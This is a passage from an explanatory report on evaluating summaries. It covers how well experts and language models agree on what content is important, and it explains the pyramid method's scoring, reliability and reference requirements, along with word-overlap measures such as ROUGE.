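|---|---|---|---|
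| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Related work | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The correlation between the models' summaries and the experts' ratings averaged only 0.24 across the four types of text, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that filled its summaries with randomly chosen content. On astrophysics and related work, the low figures partly reflect disagreement among the experts, who matched each other about as well as the models matched them.

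Disagreement among experts explains less of the models' poor performance on the trials, where the experts agreed better. GPT-4o's summaries of trials had a correlation of 0.24 with the physicians' ratings, below the random baseline's 0.31. All three physicians gave the statistical results the top rating of 5, but these results scored only 2.5 on the same scale in the summaries. A study's implications and recommendations scored 4.6 in the summaries, while the physicians' average rating was 2.0. One physician felt that readers should draw the implications for themselves. Some models did much better on meetings. Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models had correlations between 0.51 and 0.59 with the experts' ratings, almost as high as the correlation between one expert and another.

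The models' importance ratings also matched their own summaries poorly. The average correlation between the ratings and salience in the summaries was 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo, a small open model, to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Ratings from different runs of the same model had an average correlation of only 0.45. Asking one of these models to rate importance is therefore a poor way to predict what it will leave out.

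This mismatch could help a checker. GPT-4o's ratings matched the physicians' at 0.56, more than twice as well as its summaries did, and the gap was similar on astrophysics and related work. A model asked to rate content may therefore identify important points that it tends to leave out when it writes a summary. The form of the test may explain some of the gap, though, because the experts also gave ratings and did not write summaries. Trienes and colleagues acknowledge that people may rate content differently from how they would select it.

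These models date from 2024 or earlier, and studies from 2026 have compared newer ones with people in other ways. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares scores for relevance, which is how well a summary selects important content. Crowd workers hardly agreed with experts, with an alpha of 0.06, while the alphas for two model judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, were at least 0.41 higher. The crowd is a weak comparison, however, because its most frequent score was 4 on every criterion, which suggests the workers may not have judged very carefully.

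Newer models also still share priorities. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) adapted the method of shrinking the word limit to study how eight models answered 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They compared the answers with a list of 243 arguments for and against. All eight models favoured socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, both in what they included and in what they kept at the shortest lengths. These were answers to questions rather than summaries of a source, but if models also share leanings when they summarise, one model will be a less independent check on another.

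### Agreement under a written rubric

Models agree more about importance when they have written rules for judging it. Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade how serious it would be to lose the same 171 clinical details from a note. Without written rules, the models' agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.177). With a written rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.662 on a larger set of 683 details.

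The two tests also differed in the models used and the details graded. The test without the rubric compared successive generations of one model family, while the test with it compared models from different families. The change of models probably doesn't explain the rise in agreement, since there is no obvious reason for models from two families to agree better than two generations of one. The change of details could have raised or lowered it. Fox and colleagues also compared one family's grades with and without the rubric and got a kappa of 0.39, so the rubric seems to have changed many of the grades. The grades under the rubric were also more severe.

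Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, later applied the same rubric to 32 findings from real notes. They matched the existing grade in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away. This shows that people and models can apply the rubric in much the same way, but not that the rubric is right about what matters, because whoever wrote it had already made many of the choices on which graders would otherwise have differed.

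### Is the disagreement about content or purpose?

People may disagree this much because researchers rarely told them what the summary was for. Mitra and colleagues asked their readers to mark the paragraphs "most important for summarizing" the article, without naming a reader or a use. Van Halteren and Teufel asked for generic summaries. Sparck Jones argued in 1998 that research on summarising should pay more attention to context, especially purpose.

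The reasons that Trienes and colleagues' experts gave for their ratings support this explanation. One astrophysicist gave a study's broader context a 1 because experts would already know it, while another gave it a 4 because context is important. In Peyrard's terms, they were assuming different values of *k*. The physicians differed similarly on the importance of how a trial selected its participants and divided them into groups. One gave this a 1 because the procedure is fairly standard, and another gave it a 4 because readers need it to judge whether the trial is valid. Agreement was highest on meetings and trials, where Trienes and colleagues think there are established conventions about what a summary should contain. Such conventions can partly make up for the lack of a stated purpose.

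The other explanation is that salience is partly a matter of choice, even when the purpose is clear. The judges in 1961 presumably had the same purpose each time they read an article, yet they repeated only 55% of their choices. If the writers who summarised the Fortuyn report had disagreed mainly because their purposes differed, we might expect them to fall into clearer groups. Even with a rubric, the models that graded clinical details reached a kappa of 0.662, well short of 1.

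Both explanations are probably right, but for different parts of a source. People agree on a few central facts without being told the summary's purpose. All 50 writers reported that Fortuyn had been murdered, and all three physicians gave a trial's main outcome the highest rating. Leaving out a fact like that is an error by almost any standard. The importance of many other facts, such as how a trial selected its participants, depends on the reader, so a checker can judge whether leaving them out is an error only after being told who the summary is for.

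Even then, some facts will be almost equally important, and a checker has no good grounds for calling it an error to include one and leave out another. One response, used by Nenkova and colleagues, is to collect several people's summaries and weight each content unit by how many of them include it, so a fact that only one writer chose gets little weight.

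## How does the pyramid method score coverage?

The pyramid method scores a summary against the combined content of several human summaries of the same source. Nenkova and Passonneau proposed it to replace comparison with a single human summary, which gave erratic scores. They tested it on material from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), an annual evaluation of summarisation systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had run since 2001.

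### Scoring against a single reference

In 2003, NIST had four people summarise each of 30 sets of about ten news articles in 100 words, then used one of the four summaries as the reference. A program split the reference into clauses. For each clause, a judge marked every sentence of the candidate summary that expressed any part of it, then estimated how much of the clause's meaning those sentences conveyed together, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. The candidate's coverage score was the average of these estimates. If a reference had four clauses, and a candidate conveyed all of one, 40% of another and nothing of the other two, it scored (1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.35.

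Competent people scored badly under this procedure. For each set, the judges also scored the three human summaries that weren't used as the reference, 90 in all. Passonneau and Nenkova calculated that these averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.82, while some machine summaries reached 0.5. Nenkova (2005), in *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire*, reports similar results for the next year, 2004, when the eight people who wrote general summaries each averaged between 0.38 and 0.50.

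The summary that scored 0.10 was about a financial crisis at Philippine Airlines and concentrated on the airline's failed talks with a possible investor, Cathay Pacific. The reference was about strikes, job cuts and a deal with the unions, and didn't mention Cathay Pacific. When Nenkova and Passonneau used the pyramid method to compare the same summary with nine others, it scored 0.63, the highest of the four original summaries. A judge who relied on the single reference also had no way to notice that another summary had left out the Cathay Pacific talks.

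NIST researchers Harman and Over found in *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* that a summary's score depended heavily on the reference. One person judged the same 50-word summaries against two different references, and the two scores differed on average by 48% of the higher one. For a set of articles about military aircraft crashes, one reference contained general remarks about how often crashes happen and how the press reports them, while the other listed the aircraft that had crashed in particular years.

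Rankings of whole systems were steadier, because good and bad luck with references partly cancelled out over many sets of articles. In 2003, the systems' scores from four different pairs of judge and reference had correlations between 0.79 and 0.90. But Harman and Over concluded that the scores weren't reliable for individual sets, which makes the procedure unsuitable for checking a single summary.

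### Building the pyramid

In the pyramid method, several people summarise the source independently. Annotators then group passages across the summaries that mean the same thing, even if worded differently, into summary content units (SCUs). An SCU's weight is the number of summaries that express it.

Nenkova and Passonneau give an example from four summaries of articles about the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Each summary has a sentence about the two suspects, and the annotators found two SCUs in these sentences.

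| Summary | Two Libyans were officially accused of the bombing | The indictment was in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| A | "two Libyans indicted" | "in 1991" |
| B | "Two Libyans were indicted" | "in 1991" |
| C | "Two Libyans, accused" | – |
| D | "Two Libyan suspects were indicted" | "in 1991" |
| Weight | 4 | 3 |

Summary C counts towards the accusation even though it doesn't use the word "indicted". Annotators read each phrase in context, so Summary D counts too, although its sentence doesn't mention the bombing. The remaining words in the four sentences went into nine other SCUs.

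Annotators have to decide how finely to divide the content. All four of the original Philippine Airlines summaries mention a debt of about $2 billion, and three add that the airline couldn't repay it. Passonneau and Nenkova split this into two SCUs, with weights of 4 and 3. They instruct annotators to prefer groupings that include more summaries, provided the phrases still match in meaning. Annotators also write a short label for each SCU, which they can revise as they go. By the 2005 conference, an SCU could include only one phrase from each summary, so a writer who repeated a fact didn't increase its weight.

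After assigning all the words, the annotators put SCUs of equal weight into the same tier, with the heaviest at the top. The Philippine Airlines pyramid had two SCUs of weight 4, six of weight 3, 12 of weight 2 and 15 of weight 1. Longer summaries and more writers make the base much wider. Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues describe 20 pyramids in *Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005*, each built from seven 250-word summaries. On average, these pyramids had 120 SCUs, of which 73 had weight 1 and only two had the full weight of 7.

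Nenkova and Passonneau's rule is that an ideal summary includes no SCU while one from a higher tier is missing, so a pyramid can have several ideal summaries. If the top tier has two SCUs and the next has four, an ideal summary of four SCUs includes both from the top tier and any two from the next, which gives six possible summaries. Two of these can differ in half their content and both get full marks.

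### Calculating the score

To score a candidate, an annotator goes through the pyramid and marks each SCU that the candidate expresses. Their total weight is

*D* = Σ *i* × *Dᵢ* (for *i* from 1 to *n*),

where *n* is the number of tiers and *Dᵢ* is the number of SCUs of weight *i* in the candidate. Anything in the candidate that isn't in the pyramid has a weight of 0.

The original pyramid score divides this total by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of SCUs:

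*P* = *D* / Max.

Suppose the candidate has *X* SCUs, including those that aren't in the pyramid. To find Max, the annotator takes *X* SCUs from the top of the pyramid downwards. If the last of them come from the tier of weight *j*, and *Tᵢ* is the number of SCUs in the tier of weight *i*, then

Max = Σ *i* × *Tᵢ* + *j* × (*X* − Σ *Tᵢ*),

where both sums run over the tiers above *j*. The ideal summary uses up those tiers and fills its remaining places from tier *j*.

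Suppose four people summarise a longer version of the industrial incident report, and annotators find 13 SCUs in their summaries. A candidate summary has five SCUs, four of which are in the pyramid. The fifth is that the plant opened in 1998, which none of the four writers mentioned.

| Weight | SCUs in the pyramid | Of these, in the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A pump failed; two workers were hurt | A pump failed |
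| 3 | The backup started; production stopped for six hours; the cause is unknown | The backup started; production stopped for six hours |
| 2 | The pump was ten years old; it failed at night; the workers went to hospital | None |
| 1 | An inspection was postponed; four other details | An inspection was postponed |

The candidate's total, *D*, is 4 + (2 × 3) + 1, or 11. An ideal summary with five SCUs would contain both SCUs of weight 4 and all three of weight 3, so Max is (2 × 4) + (3 × 3), or 17. The score is 11 / 17, or about 0.65.

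The annotator can also list the important SCUs that the candidate left out:

- Two workers were hurt (weight 4).
- The cause is unknown (weight 3).

Replacing the opening date and the postponed inspection with these would raise the total to 17 and the score to 1. The three missing SCUs of weight 2 are also more important than those two facts, but an ideal summary of this size has no room for them.

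Nenkova and Passonneau made a list like this for another of the original Philippine Airlines summaries, using the nine other summaries as references. The summary scored 0.52 and left out four heavily weighted facts: that the airline had asked Cathay Pacific for help, that the talks had collapsed, that they collapsed partly because the airline refused to cut jobs, and that the country's president had brokered an agreement to end the shutdown. A judge using the original single reference could have noticed only the last omission.

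### Adjusting for summaries that are too short

The original score works like precision in a search engine. It measures how well a summary uses its space, but not whether it includes enough information. A candidate containing only the fact that two workers were hurt would total 4 out of a possible 4 and get a perfect score.

Nenkova and colleagues therefore describe a modified score that works more like recall. It still divides *D* by the total weight of an ideal summary, but the ideal summary now has as many SCUs as the average reference. An SCU's weight is the number of references it appears in, so adding up all the weights in the pyramid and dividing by the number of references gives this average. In the example, it is (8 + 9 + 6 + 5) / 4, or 7. An ideal summary with seven SCUs would include the top two tiers and two SCUs of weight 2, for a total weight of 21. The five-SCU candidate now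 scores 11 / 21, or about 0.52, and the one that mentions only the injured workers scores 4 / 21, or about 0.19.

The modified score is more useful for checking omissions, but it ignores padding. If the five-SCU candidate dropped the plant's opening date, its original score would rise from 0.65 to 0.79, because the ideal summary would shrink to four SCUs with a total weight of 14. Its modified score would stay at 0.52. Under the modified score, only the word limit discourages a writer from adding irrelevant facts. Without a limit, a candidate could include all 13 SCUs and score 28 / 21, or 1.33. Nenkova and colleagues say that scores above 1 never occur in practice, because even human writers include some minor content before they have covered everything important.

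The modified score also saves work, because the original score requires annotators to divide all the content that isn't in the pyramid into SCUs just to count them. Passonneau and colleagues found that annotators did this very inconsistently in 2005. The 2006 conference used only the modified score.

Published modified scores may not all be comparable, because papers define the average number of SCUs per reference differently. The 2005 paper divides the number of different SCUs by the number of references, so an SCU that all seven writers included counts only once. For the pyramids in that paper, this gives an average of 17. Counting every SCU in every summary, as the 2007 definition requires, gives 32. Using the smaller average lowers the target and so produces higher scores.

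Even good summaries score well below 1. In 2005, NIST held back two human summaries of each topic and scored them alongside the systems' summaries. The two sets of human summaries averaged 0.54 and 0.49 on the original score, while the best system averaged 0.25.

### What the method assumes

The weights measure a fact's importance by the number of writers who include it. This has the advantage of relying on what people do when they have to choose, without asking anyone to rate importance on a scale. But a few writers are a small sample. If 60% of competent writers would include a fact, there is still an 18% chance that at most one of four references includes it.

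Passonneau and Nenkova saw signs of such accidents when they asked more people to summarise the same news after reading the four original summaries. Occasionally, a fact that only one of the original writers had included appeared in all the new summaries. The fact's original weight was probably too low, although seeing it in a summary may have made it seem more important to the new writers.

The number of writers who include a fact also doesn't show how much harm leaving it out would do. In the example, a candidate that omits the injured workers loses four points, but it can regain them by mentioning the pump's age and the time of the failure. If three of four doctors forget to mention a patient's allergy, the allergy gets the lowest weight in the pyramid. If all four forget, it isn't in the pyramid, and a candidate that mentions it gets no credit. Nenkova and colleagues point out that the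 method would work with other weights, and that they chose the number of writers as the most natural option. Different weights could make the top tier count for more, but they couldn't give credit for a fact that every writer had missed.

The formulas also treat SCUs as independent, although many aren't. In *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*, Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues give an example from articles about the *Kursk*, a Russian submarine. The fact that it sank in the Barents Sea had a weight of 4, and the fact that its escape hatch was too badly damaged for rescuers to dock had a weight of 1. A candidate summary gets a point for mentioning the hatch even if it never mentions the submarine.

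Dependence can also make one omission count twice. A summary that leaves out the accusation against the two Libyans can hardly give its date, so it loses seven points instead of four. Nenkova and Passonneau noticed that when two SCUs are related, the lighter one usually depends on the heavier one. An ideal summary takes the heaviest SCUs first, so it will usually include the context that its lighter SCUs need, but a real summary may not.

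Finally, the method assumes that the writers are equally able. Each summary adds one to the weight of every SCU it expresses, whether its writer was an expert or had skimmed the source. The students' less consistent summaries of the Fortuyn report suggest that differences in ability matter. If one writer misreads the source, the mistake can enter the pyramid as an SCU of weight 1, and a candidate summary that makes the same mistake earns a point for it.

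A false statement that isn't in the pyramid gets a weight of 0, the same as a true but irrelevant one. Passonneau and Nenkova mentioned that false statements could get a negative weight, but the systems of 2003 rarely made any. Language models do make false statements, so a summary with a high pyramid score still needs a separate check for addition errors.

Writers also need a shared idea of what the summary is for. For the 2005 conference, NIST gave them a question to answer, such as what American tobacco companies had done to expand overseas, and told them whether to be specific or general. Still, 60% of the SCUs in the average pyramid appeared in only one writer's summary, compared with 40% in a group of pyramids from 2003. The 2005 summaries were longer and covered more articles, which may explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't show whether the questions helped.

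### Who does the hard work

Once a pyramid exists, checking a candidate against it is fairly simple. The annotator only has to judge whether the candidate expresses each SCU, and doesn't have to read the source or decide what is important. A typical pyramid in 2005 required about 120 of these judgements on a 250-word text. With practice and a shared set of instructions, different annotators give similar scores.

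People make the hard decisions earlier, when they write the references. The average topic in 2005 had 30 articles of about 720 words each, or roughly 22,000 words. Dang estimated in *Overview of DUC 2005* that each human summary took about five hours. At that rate, the seven references for each pyramid took about 35 hours, and the references for all 20 pyramids took about 700. Five annotators at Columbia University then each built four pyramids and reviewed four built by their colleagues. Nenkova and Passonneau called this stage "laborious" and hoped to automate at least part of it.

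The pyramid method therefore still requires someone to repeat the writer's selection. In 2005, seven people did this for each topic before anyone checked a candidate summary. This made sense for a conference, because each pyramid was used to score 27 summaries, so the writers' time came to about 1.3 hours per summary scored. A hospital that wanted to check one summary of one patient's stay would first need several doctors to summarise the notes themselves, and it could then use one of their summaries instead.

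## How reliable are pyramid scores?

A pyramid score depends on the people who write the reference summaries, the annotators who sort the references' content into SCUs, and the annotators who look for those SCUs in the candidate summary. If other people in any of these roles would have produced a very different score, the score is a poor guide to the candidate. Consistency was supposed to be the method's strength. According to *QAPyramid* (2024), which describes a recent variant, the pyramid method improved reproducibility because references define what a summary should contain and small units are less ambiguous to judge than a long text.

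### Do annotators build the same pyramid?

Nenkova and Passonneau each built a pyramid from the same four summaries of news about Philippine Airlines. To compare the pyramids, they treated each word as an item and its SCU as the label. They ignored trivial differences, such as whether a phrase began at "after" or at the next word, and gave partial credit for SCUs that overlapped. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, above 0.67, a common threshold for good reliability.

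The two pyramids also gave the four summaries similar scores and the same ranking. Three of the scores changed by 0.03 or less, and the fourth dropped from 0.82 to 0.74.

This evidence is narrow because it comes from one set of four short summaries and two annotators who had invented the method. *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) extended the test to five pairs of independently built pyramids. *Automated Pyramid Summarization Evaluation* (Gao, Sun and Passonneau, 2019) reports agreement of 0.61 to 0.89 for ten pyramids, presumably the same ones. Agreement was usually good, but at least one result fell below the threshold.

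Teufel and van Halteren found something similar with factoids. They worked separately on summaries of an article about Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, and their agreement on how to define the factoids had a kappa of 0.70. One of them recorded Iraq's promise to withdraw soon, once things were stable, as a single factoid, while the other split it into two. Many of their disagreements were slips of attention. Each then saw a list of the discrepancies and corrected their own work without discussion, which raised kappa to 0.81.

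How finely annotators split the content can affect the score. Suppose all four writers in the industrial example mention that two workers were hurt. One annotator makes this a single SCU of weight 4. Another splits it into "workers were hurt" and "there were two of them", each of weight 4. A summary that omits the injuries then loses four points under the first pyramid and eight under the second.

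### Do they find the same SCUs in a candidate summary?

The 2005 Document Understanding Conference tested this on a larger scale. Conference participants and other volunteers, 26 in all, compared summaries with the Columbia team's pyramids. They had no training and little time. On six of the 20 topics, two people independently annotated all 27 summaries.

Nenkova and colleagues measured agreement with a version of alpha that gives partial credit when two annotators find the same SCU a different number of times. These differences arose because machine summaries often repeated content. They also calculated the correlation between the resulting scores. The table lists the six topics, starting with the one where the annotators agreed least about SCUs.

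| Topic number | Agreement on SCUs (alpha) | Correlation of original scores | Correlation of modified scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 407 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 695 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 426 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 324 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 633 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The two pairs of annotators who agreed best about the SCUs produced the least similar scores. With only six pairs, this may be chance, but it shows that good agreement on scores doesn't require good agreement on content.

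Two annotators can give a summary the same score but disagree about what it omits, because a score adds up weights and different SCUs can have the same total. Suppose a candidate summary of the industrial report says that the failure put two people in hospital overnight. One annotator matches this to "the workers went to hospital" and "it failed at night", which have a weight of 2 each. Another matches it to "two workers were hurt", which has a weight of 4. Both add four points, so the scores are identical, but only the first annotator will list the workers' injuries as an omission.

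A pyramid may contain two similar SCUs with different weights, so annotators who find nearly the same content can arrive at different totals.

Correlations also hide some disagreement, since they can be perfect even when one annotator is consistently more generous than the other. Two of the 27 summaries on each topic were written by people, and on average these scored far above the rest. When comparing pyramid scores with other measures, Nenkova and colleagues point out that such outliers inflate correlations. The human summaries probably did so here too.

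Passonneau and colleagues also report a simpler measure of overlap, the Dice coefficient, which averaged about 0.73 across the six topics. At that level, if two annotators each find eight SCUs in a summary, they have about six in common, and each finds about two that the other doesn't. That is a lot of disagreement for anyone who wants a list of what the summary left out.

The two scores for a summary differed by about 0.06 on average. Nenkova and colleagues treat smaller differences as meaningless, partly because different annotators produce them. A difference of 0.06 is modest for human summaries, which usually score between 0.5 and 0.9 on short news topics. It was large for the systems of 2005, whose average modified scores ran from 0.06 to 0.20, so losing 0.06 would have moved the top system to the middle of the field.

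Careless work explains some of the disagreement. On topic 324, one annotator was short of time and didn't run the program that checked for consistency. A third person later annotated the same summaries, using a reduced pyramid without the SCUs of weight 1. This person's alpha was 0.69 with one of the original annotators and 0.56 with the other, which suggests that the latter was less reliable. Disagreement between two annotators can't show by itself which one is less reliable.

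The reduced pyramid had 50 SCUs instead of 89, so it needed far fewer judgements. Passonneau and colleagues concluded that leaving out the least important SCUs didn't make the annotation worse. The scores did match less well, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.77 on the modified score, but one of those comparisons involves the less reliable annotator.

Annotators seem to agree more when they have more practice and time. Gao and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.78 for matching summaries by 16 systems to pyramids on three topics, citing Passonneau's study of the 2003 conference material. The annotators in that study had more training than those in 2005 and no deadline. Teufel and van Halteren reached kappas of 0.86 and 0.87 when they marked factoids from an agreed list. Nenkova and colleagues attribute part of this higher agreement to a different way of counting the decisions.

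### Does the score depend on who wrote the references?

To find out how many references a pyramid needs, Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of news articles. For each set, four summaries came from the 2003 conference, and students with strong verbal skills wrote the other six. Nenkova and Passonneau then scored each summary against pyramids built from different combinations of the other nine.

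With a single reference, the choice of who wrote it could change a summary's score by as much as 0.5. One summary got about 0.3 against one reference and nearly 0.8 against another. The range narrowed as more references were added to the pyramids.

They also checked how often a small pyramid would lead to the wrong conclusion about which of two summaries was better. They took the result with nine references as correct, and counted two summaries as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.06. A small pyramid can produce a false difference between equal summaries, miss a real difference, or reverse the order. The table gives false differences as a share of the equal pairs, and missed differences and reversals as shares of the unequal pairs.

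| References | False difference | Missed difference | Reversal | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| 2 | 27% | 23% | 3% | 26% |
| 3 | 16% | 19% | 1% | 18% |
| 4 | 9% | 17% | 0% | 14% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 0% | 10% |
| 6 | 2% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

Pyramid scores based on a single reference summary were wrong in about a third of comparisons. With four references, reversals almost disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were missed differences, which Nenkova and Passonneau considered the mildest kind. They recommended four or five references as a compromise between accuracy and effort.

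In a second test, they ranked five summaries at a time and found a similar pattern. The average correlation with the nine-reference ranking was 0.41 for one reference, 0.65 for two, 0.77 for three and 0.87 for four.

Both tests probably make small pyramids look somewhat better than they are. In the comparison of pairs, each small pyramid was built from some of the same nine references that determined the correct answer. A pyramid of eight references has eight of the full pyramid's nine writers, so their results could hardly differ. The error rates show how quickly scores approach those from these nine writers, but nine other writers might have produced different scores.

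### The summary that fell from first to last

Scores based on only a few references can be misleading, as the Philippine Airlines summaries show. Nenkova and Passonneau scored each of the four original summaries first against the other three, then against all nine others.

| Writer | Score with three references | Score with nine references |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| H | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| I | 0.59 | 0.60 |
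| J | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The six extra references reversed the ranking. Writer A's summary had looked best because it contained three of the four facts shared by all three original references, but it contained only a third of the facts found in at least six of the nine references. Writer A left out the failed talks with Cathay Pacific, which had a low weight in the three-reference pyramid but a high weight in the nine-reference one.

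The annotation was not at fault. Three writers were too small a sample to show that most people would consider the talks important.

This was an extreme case. A scored unusually high with the original three references; its average over all possible groups of three was 0.46. Each of the four summaries was also scored against a different group of references, whereas in the error table both summaries in a pair were scored against the same group. On the Lockerbie articles, the four original summaries ranked in the same order with three references as with nine. But someone with only three references can't tell whether their ranking would hold with more.

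### Five references or thirty?

Teufel and van Halteren concluded that a stable consensus needs far more writers, around 20 to 30. They had 20 human and 16 machine summaries of the Kuwait article. They drew two random samples of reference summaries, allowing repeats, and ranked all 36 summaries against each sample. If the samples contain enough references, the two rankings should be nearly the same. With ten references in each sample, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.76. It did not pass 0.9 until each sample had 19 references.

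They described ranking with ten references as "almost random". This is an exaggeration, given a correlation of 0.76, but individual summaries' scores did vary a lot between samples.

Nenkova and colleagues argue that the two estimates don't conflict, because the two groups set different standards. Teufel and van Halteren counted every change of order, however small the difference in score. Nenkova and colleagues illustrate the effect with six systems:

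| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 | System 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pyramid | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Second pyramid | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The order has reversed completely, so the rank correlation is −1. But no two systems differ by as much as 0.06 under either pyramid, so Nenkova and colleagues would treat all six as equal both times and call the result perfectly stable. They also say that Teufel and van Halteren required an average correlation above 0.95, which is stricter than the 0.87 they themselves had accepted for four references.

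The designs also differed in a way that Nenkova and colleagues don't discuss. Teufel and van Halteren compared two samples drawn separately, so chance affected both rankings. Nenkova and Passonneau compared small pyramids with a fixed ranking based on nine references. Chance lowers the correlation less in that design, so fewer references will seem to be needed. Teufel and van Halteren also apparently used the same human summary as both reference and candidate. Its score would rise whenever it was in the sample, which would make their rankings less stable.

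The number of reference summaries needed depends on what the scores are for. Four or five are usually enough to tell a clearly better short summary from a worse one. Teufel and van Halteren also wanted to tell system builders which vital information a particular summary lacked, and they expected this feedback to be reliable only with about 20 to 30 references.

### Ranking systems is easier than checking one summary

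Most of the evidence for pyramids concerns rankings of whole systems. *Formal and functional assessment of the pyramid method for summary content evaluation* (2009) describes the most demanding test, which Passonneau ran on material from the 2003 conference. Different annotators independently built two sets of pyramids and matched the systems' summaries to them. The two sets of scores ranked the systems in essentially the same order, although Gao and colleagues note that the SCUs in the two versions typically didn't match exactly. The test seems to have changed only the annotators, so it doesn't show how much the ranking depended on who wrote the references.

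Averaging scores over many sources makes comparisons between systems more reliable. Suppose one system is truly better than another by 0.05, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a comparison on one source will put the worse system ahead 36% of the time. With averages over 20 sources, that falls to 6%.

Rankings can be uncertain when systems score close together. In 2005, the original score, the modified score and overall ratings by NIST's judges each put a different system first. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Passonneau and colleagues found that in most cases only the weakest system was significantly worse than others. The number of references isn't the only thing that affects how well scores separate systems. The 2006 conference used four references per topic instead of seven, yet sixteen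 systems did significantly better than a simple baseline, compared with two the year before. Passonneau and colleagues attribute this to better systems, clearer instructions and more careful annotation.

A system's average is also a poor guide to any one of its summaries. On one of the hardest topics in 2006, former US President Jimmy Carter's international work, the four best systems included the two best overall, but also one from the bottom group and another that ranked close to the bottom. The average score was 0.065 on the hardest topic and 0.357 on the easiest. A score of 0.2 would be excellent on the first and poor on the second, so a hospital couldn't use the same pass mark for every patient's summary.

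Under NIST's older procedure, scores for single summaries also depended heavily on the judge. In 2002, Harman and Over kept the reference the same and changed only the judge. The highest and lowest scores for a 50-word summary differed by about 48% on average, much the same as when they changed only the reference, but the ranking of systems barely changed. Pyramid annotators decide whether a summary contains an SCU, which is easier than estimating what percentage of a clause's meaning it conveys. But their scores for single summaries still vary more than the averages do.

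Checking for omissions is harder still, because the checker has to judge each fact correctly. Adding up many SCUs smooths out errors in a summary's score, just as averaging over many sources does for a system's score, but it doesn't correct errors in a list of missing facts. Suppose a pyramid has ten important SCUs, and an annotator has a 5% chance of misjudging whether the candidate expresses each one. The score will usually be close to correct. But if the mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that the annotator will misjudge at least one SCU, and so report a false omission or overlook a real one.

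The weights of individual facts are also less stable than the total. Suppose 80% of competent writers would include one fact and 40% would include another, and they choose independently. With four references, the less important fact has a 19% chance of getting at least as much weight as the more important one. With nine references, the chance is about 5%.

Passonneau argued in 2006 that how much agreement is enough depends on how people will use the annotations. By that standard, an alpha of 0.6 can be good enough for comparing systems over 20 topics and too low for deciding whether one patient's summary left out something important.

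A few references are still enough to catch the most obvious omissions. If 95% of writers would mention a fact, there is a 98% chance that at least four out of five references include it, and leaving it out of a candidate summary is almost certainly a mistake. Judging facts in the middle of the pyramid takes many more writers. Each summary for the 2005 topics took an estimated five hours to write, and at that rate 20 references for a single source would take 100 hours.

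## Can a cheaper comparison with a reference do the job?

A large pyramid takes 100 hours of writing for a single source, which is far too long for everyday checking. Researchers have tried many less laborious ways to compare a summary with content that people have already selected. Each one saves work by giving up the meaning of the words, the weights that come from having several writers, or the judgement of trained annotators.

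### Word overlap

For most of the past two decades, the standard automatic measure of a summary's content was ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary being checked. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words instead, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

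None of these measures accounts for meaning. Suppose the reference is "A pump failed and two workers were hurt". The candidate "Two employees suffered injuries when a pump broke" has the same content but shares only three of the reference's eight words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.375. "A pump failed but no workers were hurt" shares six and scores 0.75, although it contradicts the most important fact.

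Nenkova and Passonneau tried an early word-overlap measure on their human-written news summaries. They ranked five summaries at a time by the words each shared with the references, ignoring very common words, and compared that ranking with one from a nine-reference pyramid. The average correlation was 0.12 with one reference, 0.35 with four and 0.33 with five. Pyramids with four references had reached 0.87 in a similar test. The word-overlap test was hard because capable people had written all the summaries and many were about equally good, but a checker of single summaries faces the same difficulty.

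Word overlap can still rank whole systems, because much of its error comes from chance differences in wording, and averaging over many sources reduces these as it does the errors in pyramid scores. Suppose a system's score on one source is its true quality plus a random error, and the errors have *v* times the variance of the true differences between systems. The correlation between true quality and the average score over *n* sources is then

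1 / √(1 + *v* / *n*).

If *v* is 10, the correlation is 0.30 with one source and 0.95 with 100. The formula assumes that errors on different sources are independent, but a system that habitually rephrases things will lose points on every source, and averaging won't correct that.

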